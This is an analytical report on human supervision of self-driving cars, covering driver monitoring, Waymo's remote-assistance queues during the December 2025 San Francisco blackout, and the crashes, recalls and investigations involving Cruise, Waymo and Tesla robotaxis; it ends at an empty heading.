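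Using police crash records, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, while Rogues with only the warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer. ProPILOT Assist may not explain the difference, which was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use the system. The difference was greatest in the dark, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were also more likely to have better headlights. The headlights, or differences between the buyers, could therefore account for it.

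These studies may have missed a safety benefit. The researchers did not know whether the automation was on when a car crashed, and the cars were five to eleven years old. Newer systems may work better. The comparison shows no clear safety benefit from adding automation to a human driver, but it does not show what would happen without the driver. A Level 2 system cannot handle many ordinary traffic situations, so it would soon crash without a human driver.

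The reverse arrangement, in which a person drives and software monitors the road, has a better record. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that automatic braking and similar features reduced claims for Mazdas built from 2015 to 2023. A computer can monitor for a closing gap all day without getting bored, and it handles the task that requires a response within a fraction of a second.

Federal investigators have repeatedly found drivers who trusted partial automation too much. NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It then opened another investigation into whether Tesla's recall, which had added stronger attention warnings, was enough. In March 2026 the NTSB concluded that overreliance on Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system had contributed to two fatal crashes,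 according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). These investigations show that driver supervision can fail with fatal results, but they can't show how often it fails because they begin with crashes.

Tesla executives have claimed that a car using Full Self-Driving, which the driver must supervise, is up to ten times safer than one driven by a human. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine those claims (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026). They objected that Tesla compares different kinds of crash outcome, and that it compares its new cars with the whole US fleet, including older vehicles.

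The senators also dispute which crashes Tesla counts. Tesla attributes a crash to the software if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. A longer window will include some crashes that drivers caused after taking over, but a shorter one can leave out crashes that drivers took over to prevent and couldn't. In Wang and Zhou's recordings, about a quarter of the conflicts in which the car was gaining on another vehicle were still unresolved after five seconds, which suggests that these omissions could matter.

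### Tesla's robotaxis, with and without monitors

Tesla launched its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with human monitors in the cars and began removing them in January 2026, which allows a rough comparison of its cars with and without monitors. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles to mid-January, or 17.5 per million miles. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a commentator's analysis of federal crash reports, counted 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles from then through September, or about 12 per million.

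The lower driverless rate does not mean that the monitors caused crashes. With so few crashes, the 95% intervals overlap widely, at roughly 10 to 29 crashes per million miles with monitors and 8 to 18 without. The software changed between the two periods, and Tesla chose where and when to remove the monitors. The early mileage is estimated from paid miles, so it may leave out empty driving, which would make the monitored rate look too high. The driverless record is also getting worse. Motorhead counted three crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September.

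Fortune compared the monitored cars' record with Tesla's figure for human drivers, one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and concluded that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often. This overstates the difference, because robotaxi companies must report contacts that a human driver would probably never mention. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) describes most of the 17 crashes reported over those months as low-speed incidents such as scraped kerbs and clipped mirrors, with other drivers at fault in a good number. IIHS researchers judged that a person would have reported only about 22% of the Level 4 crashes they studied. If the same share held for Tesla, a person would have reported about three of the 14 crashes, close to the number expected of human drivers.

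A monitor was present in all 17 of those incidents, according to Electrek. Monitors may have prevented many others, but prevented crashes do not appear in crash reports. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two crashes happened while a remote operator was driving with the monitor still aboard, so the monitor was not supervising the software in those cases.

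The newer Cybercab provides little evidence so far. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists four driverless crashes and four with a human supervisor, but doesn't give the mileage for either group.

### Supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco

Chen and Shladover made a broader comparison, using public records for a single city and leaving out freeways.

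| Vehicles | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated, with a monitor | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid service | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid service | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

Automated cars with human monitors crashed about as often as Uber drivers. Driverless Waymo cars crashed slightly less often, but 14 crashes are too few to distinguish their rate from the other two.

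The monitored group is at a disadvantage because companies put monitors in cars whose software is not yet ready to drive alone. The group combines test fleets from Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox at different stages of development. If a company removes the monitor only once the software is good, driverless cars will have the better record even if every monitor was useful. For the same reason, we can't tell from a low driverless rate what would happen if companies removed monitors from all their test cars.

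Other differences affect the comparison in both directions. Driverless cars did more of their driving at night, when there was less traffic. Their companies had to report every contact, however slight, while Uber drivers may not have reported every scrape. Chen and Shladover conclude that the samples are too small to say whether the automated systems are safer than human drivers.

The best evidence in the table for keeping a monitor comes from Cruise, whose driverless cars crashed about four times as often as the monitored fleets. One would expect this if a company removed its monitors too soon. But the table does not separate Cruise's monitored cars from other companies', so we cannot tell from it how much the monitors had contributed to safety.

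### When a monitor helps

A monitor helps most when the software is weak, because there are more errors to catch and because frequent errors keep the monitor alert and in practice. In an invented example, early software would cause 100 crashes in a million miles, and a monitor prevents 90 of them. A later version would cause only four over the same distance, but the monitor has become less attentive and prevents two. A few mistaken interventions could cancel that benefit, so a monitor who was essential early in testing may add little later. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the greatest investment in training its operators.

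Whether a person at the wheel can help also depends on how quickly the hazard develops. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown could work if a process could safely run for several minutes while the operator found out what was wrong. If a failure becomes dangerous within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. So a person monitoring the car can help with a closed freeway lane or a junction with dead traffic lights, but not with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

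Short shifts should help because vigilance declines quickly. Professional monitors can take turns and train for failures in a simulator, which private owners on a long motorway drive cannot be expected to do. But even professional monitors do not prevent every crash. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety monitor in the driver's seat.

Attention checks can detect when someone has looked away or let go of the wheel, but people learn to satisfy them. Many drivers in the IIHS research quickly learned how often Autopilot would remind them to pay attention. Bainbridge saw the same problem with operators who had to keep a written log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. IIHS rated the safeguards on partly automated cars and found most of them too weak (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has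 work to do*).

Giving the driver some of the steering may work better than checking on a driver who has nothing to do. Some systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, while others switch off and have to be restarted. In a survey of 1,260 owners, those whose systems stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous (IIHS, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*). The survey did not measure how they actually drove.

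## What happens when the car has to ask a remote person?

Unlike a monitor in the driver's seat, a remote agent sees a car only when the car's software sends a request. This removes much of the boredom of monitoring and lets one person serve dozens of cars, but how long a car waits for an answer then depends on how many others are waiting. On an ordinary day the wait lasts seconds. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, requests arrived faster than Waymo's agents could answer them, and cars stood still at junctions across the city.

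### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo car reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out. Its software treats the junction as a four-way stop, so the car halts at the line and gives way. If the software can't determine whether the car may go, it requests a confirmation check. A dispatch program passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene, chooses an answer and sends it back, and the software uses or rejects it. The agent then returns to a general pool, and the agent's next request may come from a car in another city.

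Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its remote agents answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the agent's thinking time. The car's software may send a request even when it could confidently proceed alone, which helps explain why it resolves most questions before an agent replies.

In many situations the car can keep driving while it waits. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, that a car asking for confirmation at a dark junction stays where it is until an agent responds.

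Agents also suggest paths around obstacles. Other requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is empty or needs cleaning. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions, police officers and tow trucks. Tesla's remote staff likewise work from a queue of requests. They can reboot a car's systems, unlock its doors, change its destination or move it a short way forwards or backwards.

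The mix of requests changes as software improves. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. The company attributes the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. Motional did not publish the total number of requests, so it is unclear whether that number also fell.

### Who answers, and how often

In February 2026, about 70 Waymo agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet has since grown to 4,488, so the same number of agents would now mean one for every 64 cars.

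These figures imply a rough upper limit on how often agents can answer. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles per hour of agent work. Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds, an agent who never paused could give 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The real number must be lower, perhaps much lower, but the published figures don't allow a closer estimate.

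All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars ask a remote person for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on their answers, argues that the public needs this number to judge how autonomous the cars are. Waymo said that the number is a trade secret and that it reveals little about the company's software, because so many requests turn out to need no answer. May Mobility said that companies count requests differently, so comparing their numbers could mislead.

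The companies have a point that the raw count can mislead, because a cautious system that checks everything will look worse than a reckless one that seldom asks. Koopman warns in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that pressure to keep requests down works against safety, because some of the worst robotaxi incidents happened when the software did not recognise that it needed help. Companies could still report how many answers changed what a car did, how often agents were wrong and how long cars waited on their worst days. None of these figures would make a car look better for failing to ask.

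Waymo is the only one of the seven with agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence rather than an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because road rules differ between countries. Waymo says it trains these agents on the rules where its cars drive and retrains everyone every six months. If an agent makes a mistake, the company also immediately withdraws their certificate until they have had more training.

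Working conditions also differ between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo assesses its agents on both correctness and handling time. Both are sensible to measure, but an agent who must be quick has less time to recheck a confusing scene.

### How far a car travels before an answer arrives

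Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A picture has to travel from the car to the agent and a command has to travel back, so the round trip takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. If the agent takes one second to react, the total is 1.3 or 1.5 seconds. The table shows how far a moving car would go in that time, and where it would stop if it then braked at 7 metres per second squared.

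| Speed | Distance before braking, US agent | Distance before braking, agent abroad | Total stopping distance, US agent | Total stopping distance, agent abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 6 m | 7 m | 7 m | 8 m |
| 30 mph | 17 m | 20 m | 30 m | 33 m |
| 65 mph | 38 m | 44 m | 98 m | 104 m |

The calculation's one-second reaction time is optimistic, because it assumes the remote person is already watching and knows what to look for. Koopman thinks a person who joins a confusing and dangerous scene without warning may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it. At 30 miles per hour, the car would cover 600 to 800 metres in that time.

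Nobody should therefore rely on a remote person to prevent a sudden collision, and the companies say they do not. Transmission delay matters most for remote driving. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it knows of no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Tesla did not disclose its delay. With Waymo's American delay, a car at Tesla's remote-driving limit of 10 miles per hour would stop within about 7 metres. That short distance makes low-speed recovery plausible, although remote operators were driving in at least two of Tesla's Austin crashes.

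The companies' average one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500, and Motional's pictures took 300 milliseconds to reach an agent while commands took 80 to return. Markey's office reasonably treats the spread as evidence that each company has set its own safety threshold, but it makes too much of the distance to the Philippines. The extra 0.2 seconds for a round trip adds less than 3 metres of travel at 30 miles per hour and makes no practical difference to a car that has already stopped, which can lose far more time waiting for an agent to become available.

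### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Some traffic lights had already failed by noon, and for several hours the cars crossed dark junctions with few problems. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back to depots because its own buildings had also lost power.

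At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and agents fell behind. Some of the cars that had asked for help stayed at the junctions, adding to the already disordered traffic. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or bring them in.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days later, says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It attributes the backlog to a concentrated spike in confirmation checks. Waymo adopted the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and says they worked during smaller outages.

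The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered it, and the average was 1.9 long stops per car. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026), a local broadcaster's report, both wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stops.

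The count of 1,593 stops overstates how often a car was waiting for an agent, because some cars were stuck in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle rather than at a dark signal. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders retrieved two, while city records show first responders moving a car at least four times. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

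In other respects the official count is too low. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo for passengers, points out that a stall of less than two minutes can also back up traffic at a junction. It adds that Waymo did not disclose the number of confirmation requests or how long agents took to answer them. Even if every recorded stop had lasted exactly two minutes, the cars would have stood still for 53 hours in total, and some stops must have lasted much longer.

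*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency wrote with its police, fire and emergency departments, describes the effects on emergency services. The agency found reports of 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on one day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

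A disabled Waymo car also held up an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. On Grant Avenue, another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The dispatcher who called about it was still on hold ten minutes later.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city's 911 operators were already handling about 40% more calls than on an average day, nearly all of them unrelated to robotaxis. Dispatchers on hold could not answer calls from the public. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

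Waymo's hotline had already failed in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes during an emergency without getting an effective response. A 2024 state law required such hotlines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds, but only from July 2026.

The backlog of confirmation checks does not explain everything that went wrong. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car out of the way, more than two and a half hours before requests surged. Faster answers to cars at dark traffic signals might not have helped them.

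### How a queue forms

Confirmation checks can immobilise much of a fleet, as a calculation with assumed numbers illustrates. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blacked-out area, and each reaches a dark signal and sends a request after every two minutes of driving. Seventy agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can clear 140 requests a minute. If no car had to queue, each would send a request every 2.5 minutes, and the fleet would send 320 a minute.

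The queue does not grow without end, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. It settles at the point where requests arrive as fast as agents clear them. If *T* is the number of minutes from request to answer, then:

800 / (2 + *T*) = 140

*T* = 800/140 − 2 = 3.7 minutes

At any moment, 280 cars would be driving, an agent would be helping 70, and 450 would be waiting for help. About two thirds of the fleet would be stopped at junctions, even with every agent working constantly.

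Queues begin to form above about 350 cars, which is 140 requests a minute multiplied by the 2.5 minutes between one car's requests. A request takes little more than 30 seconds below that number, but every additional 100 cars above it add 43 seconds to everyone's wait. A company with a small fleet could therefore use the same rule for years without seeing that it would cause delays in a larger one.

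If the cars asked at only one signal in ten, each would drive for about 20 minutes between requests. The 800 cars would then send 39 requests a minute, agents would be busy just over a quarter of the time, and queues would nearly vanish. Keeping a check at every signal would instead mean hiring more people, for a total of about 160 agents, who would have to be at their desks when the lights went out.

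The example does not reconstruct what happened in San Francisco. Waymo reported 7,000 crossings over 11 hours, or about 11 a minute. Even if half of them had happened within a single hour, there would have been fewer than 60 a minute, and 70 agents who took 30 seconds each could have confirmed them all without falling behind.

So either the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 agents were available for these requests. The second is quite possible, because the 70 agents serve every city and each can answer only the types of question they are certified for. A car may also have sent more than one request at the same junction.

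Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suggested other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Smith writes that companies often manage their queues of requests badly, which can make delays grow faster than a staff shortage alone would. Images from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an agent answers the third car in a line first, that car still cannot move, and it may need to ask again when it reaches the junction. A better system would recognise which car was holding up the others and move its request to the front of the queue.

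### Preparing for the next surge

Koopman argues that remote assistance needs reserve staff who can start quickly, because a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Call centres, whose callers have unrelated problems, can usually plan for an average day. Koopman adds that the more readily a company's cars ask for help, the larger the reserve has to be.

Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross more dark junctions without a remote check, and its staff get an alert when requests about failed signals suddenly increase. The company told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

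Zoox says it limits demand in another way, by monitoring how busy its agents are and making fewer robotaxis available if they cannot keep up. In the worked example, keeping the number of cars below 350 would have the same effect as more than doubling the staff. But cars already carrying passengers are hard to take off the road immediately. Waymo told the supervisors that it had not stopped immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations.

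None of these measures helps if an earthquake takes down the mobile network along with the traffic lights, because the cars can't reach the remote agents, however many there are. The companies say that their cars will pull over if they lose the connection, but finding somewhere to stop would be much harder for hundreds of cars on damaged and crowded streets than for one car with a bad signal.

Waymo's cars have caused jams in San Francisco since the blackout. On 4 July 2026, some ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, the company paused its service there after several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Neither report links the jams to slow answers from remote agents, and a faster answer would not have made the flooded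 streets passable.

Tesla used the blackout to argue for keeping people closer to the car. Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators* describes a February 2026 filing in which Tesla presented its combination of drivers in the cars and remote operators in the United States as more reliable than Waymo's driverless service. This is a reasonable argument for junctions where the traffic lights are out, since a driver in one car does not become slower when 800 other cars need help. But that advantage comes from the driver in the car, so it does not show that Tesla's remote operators would have coped on their own.

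### The school bus in Austin

An agent can also reply promptly and be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin, Texas. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop.

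An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. After three other vehicles drove past the bus, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but there was no crash.

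Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence might explain the mistake. Both are less likely because the agent was in the United States, where Waymo's centres have a shorter delay, and the licensing concern is about agents in the Philippines. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. The agent may have misread the picture, seen it too late or chosen the wrong answer.

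Koopman describes a similar earlier case in San Francisco. A remote agent told a Waymo car that a red light was green, and the car entered the junction into the path of a vehicle with the right of way. Nobody was seriously hurt.

In both cases the car had little basis for rejecting the wrong answer. When the agent's answer decides what the car does, the agent's error rate replaces the software's. Suppose the software on its own would wrongly pass two of every 100 active school buses it was unsure about. Asking an agent would help if agents were wrong about one of those 100 buses, but do harm if they were wrong about three. Waymo logs every exchange between a car and an agent, so it could compare the two rates, but it has not published either.

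### Too much deference, or too little ability?

The San Francisco blackout and the Austin school bus incident can both support the view that the cars deferred too much to remote people. In San Francisco, the cars could apply the rule for dark signals and crossed thousands of them, but an old precaution kept some waiting in the road for an answer. In Austin, the software had done better than the drivers around it until a remote person gave it the wrong answer. On this view, removing unnecessary requests would make the service safer and faster.

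But the cars may have asked for help because they were not ready to drive without it. A competent taxi driver does not need to call an office before crossing a dark junction. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably at Level 3, not Level 4. Stopping at a busy junction and blocking traffic hardly fits the purpose of a minimal risk condition.

The 7,000 crossings do not show which of these readings is right, because they include crossings that agents approved. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many crossings agents approved, or what the cars would have done without an answer. The Taxi Workers Alliance quotes observers who reported seeing some Waymo cars drive through dark junctions without stopping. If these scattered internet reports are accurate, some of the cars needed to be more cautious that evening.

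The problem is even harder when police direct traffic, as they had to at some San Francisco junctions during the blackout. A car that crosses dark signals more decisively must also notice an officer telling it to wait. Waymo's November 2026 recall covered this weakness. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that drivers at a failed signal also work out who goes first with nods and waves that no traffic code lists. Marking a region as blacked out does not teach a car to read these gestures.

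The right amount of deference probably differs between the two cases. A signal without power may stay dark for hours, so a car that waits for certainty blocks the road and gains very little information. Waymo's decision to cut back on checks makes sense there, provided its cars can recognise an officer in the junction. A school bus drives away within a few minutes, so the car in Austin could have waited until the stop arms folded in and lost very little time.

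## What goes wrong when the car relies on its own judgement?

Remote staff can do little when a car does not alert them to a problem. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and almost instantly drove on with her trapped underneath, because its software had misclassified the collision. Waymo's cars have since passed stopped school buses, driven into floodwater and entered closed freeway lanes. An attentive person at the wheel would probably have prevented most of these errors, because there was time to see that something was wrong. That person would have helped much less in Santa Monica, where a child ran out from between two cars.

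### The Cruise crash

Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mainly about what the company told regulators. The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into one timeline.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a woman stepped into a crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. An empty Cruise car and a Nissan in the next lane had just got a green light and were accelerating towards her. She crossed in front of the Cruise car, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her and fled. The times in the table start when the Cruise car hit her.

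| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk, with the Cruise car moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, and the car has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The software predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her and from then on detects her only intermittently |
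| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The car pulled over because its software had recorded a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to leave the traffic lane after many kinds of collision and to stay put after others. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software could make the wrong choice when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped when it did only because a wheel was slipping against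 her. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The software made things worse by following a safety procedure, as it pulled over to try to reach a minimal risk condition. The car had also driven badly before the impact. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the car more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane because it predicted she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. NHTSA identified two public reports of other Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

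A driver who waited until the pedestrian entered the lane could not have avoided hitting her. At 18.4 miles per hour, firm braking would have used about 4.8 of the 6.6 metres available, leaving 0.2 seconds to react. But the Nissan had hit her two seconds earlier, and a driver could have reacted to that. With the same braking, anyone who began to brake within about 2.3 seconds of that first impact would have stopped before reaching her. Cruise staff said it was unrealistic to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a crash. Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved.

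The case for involving a human is much stronger for the dragging. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and not driven on without investigating. Remote agents connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that either a safety driver in the car or a rule to wait for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Such a rule would have had little downside here, since the car had already stopped.

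### School buses

Waymo's software already had a rule for school buses, but some of its cars broke it because they were also designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove past it while its lights were still flashing.

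The first case Waymo knows of in which one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus was on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says media reports prompted the investigation. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

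Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's public schools documented six. According to the Austin district's complaint, quoted by GovTech, one car passed a bus just after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student "was still in the road".

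On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the correction had been adequate. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The correction therefore did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year passed between the correction and the query, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate per mile had dropped sharply. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total count is hidden, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

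NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. At least one, on 12 January, followed a wrong answer from a remote agent, so the original fault does not explain them all.

Waymo maintains that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses even before the correction. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Both claims are hard to check because the number of recorded violations depends on how they are detected. Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta rely on witnesses. People break the rule too, as five other drivers did in the January incident the NTSB described.

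A trained monitor would probably have prevented most of the violations that the August release caused. The car had already slowed or stopped, so the monitor would only have had to keep it from driving on. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman points out that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars, or used bus-tracking apps to route them around the buses.

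### Floods, closed lanes and emergency crews

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car had found the hazard but chosen the wrong response, so better sensors would not have helped. A careful driver would have stopped, although many people also misjudge floodwater.

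The freeway incidents happened partly because the cars failed to recognise the scene. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the software in the Bay Area incidents put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

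A car whose planner adds up penalties might fail to avoid a closure because a weight was badly chosen, which an engineer can change. The failure is harder to correct if the perception stage missed the closure, because the planner cannot penalise it. Waymo's June update addressed both causes and made the cars slow down when they detected they might be in a construction zone. It also made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one.

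Closed-lane incidents continued after the update. Rivers reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November. A day later, a Waymo car moved onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. These last incidents led to California's freeway ban, which KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) says will remain until Waymo shows the regulator that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

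One incident with an officer directing traffic ended in a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Together with Waymo's description of the fault, this suggests that the car stopped obeying the signal when it could no longer see the officer. The Cruise software similarly lost track of a pedestrian after tracking them for more than half a minute. Most drivers would remember for a few seconds that an officer had told them to wait, or that someone had just fallen in the road.

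Emergency crews have had trouble with both Cruise and Waymo cars. In August 2023, a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, injuring the robotaxi's passenger, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to scale back its operations. Waymo cars also obstructed fire crews during the December 2025 blackout. A human driver can hear a firefighter shout and reverse out of the way, but a stopped robotaxi may not move until someone reaches its remote staff.

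Cones, water and police lights are usually visible for several seconds, so handling these scenes is the best practical reason to have a person in the car, provided that person is still paying attention.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school, then drove on at 17 miles per hour. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing on the other side of the street and hurried across between two vehicles. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says the Waymo car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

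Waymo argues that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at a higher speed. This is plausible if the human driver was also travelling at 17 miles per hour. Suppose the girl came into view 5 metres ahead. Software that began braking after 0.3 seconds, slowing the car at 7 metres per second squared, would hit her at about 10 miles per hour. A person who needed one second to react would hit her at 17 miles per hour, before touching the brakes.

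But a careful driver might have been going more slowly on a street full of parents and children. At 10 miles per hour, even a driver with the one-second delay would hit her at about 8, doing slightly less harm in this invented case than the faster software. Software travelling at 10 would stop before reaching her, but comparing the two drivers at the same starting speed leaves out the choice of speed, which is part of what people disagree about.

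The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended about 40 feet before it. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and whether it kept to the posted limits. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

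Once the girl appeared, a monitor would have had almost no chance of braking before the software did. A monitor might have slowed the car earlier, but so might a rule written by Waymo's engineers to slow all its cars outside schools at drop-off time.

### When many cars make the same mistake

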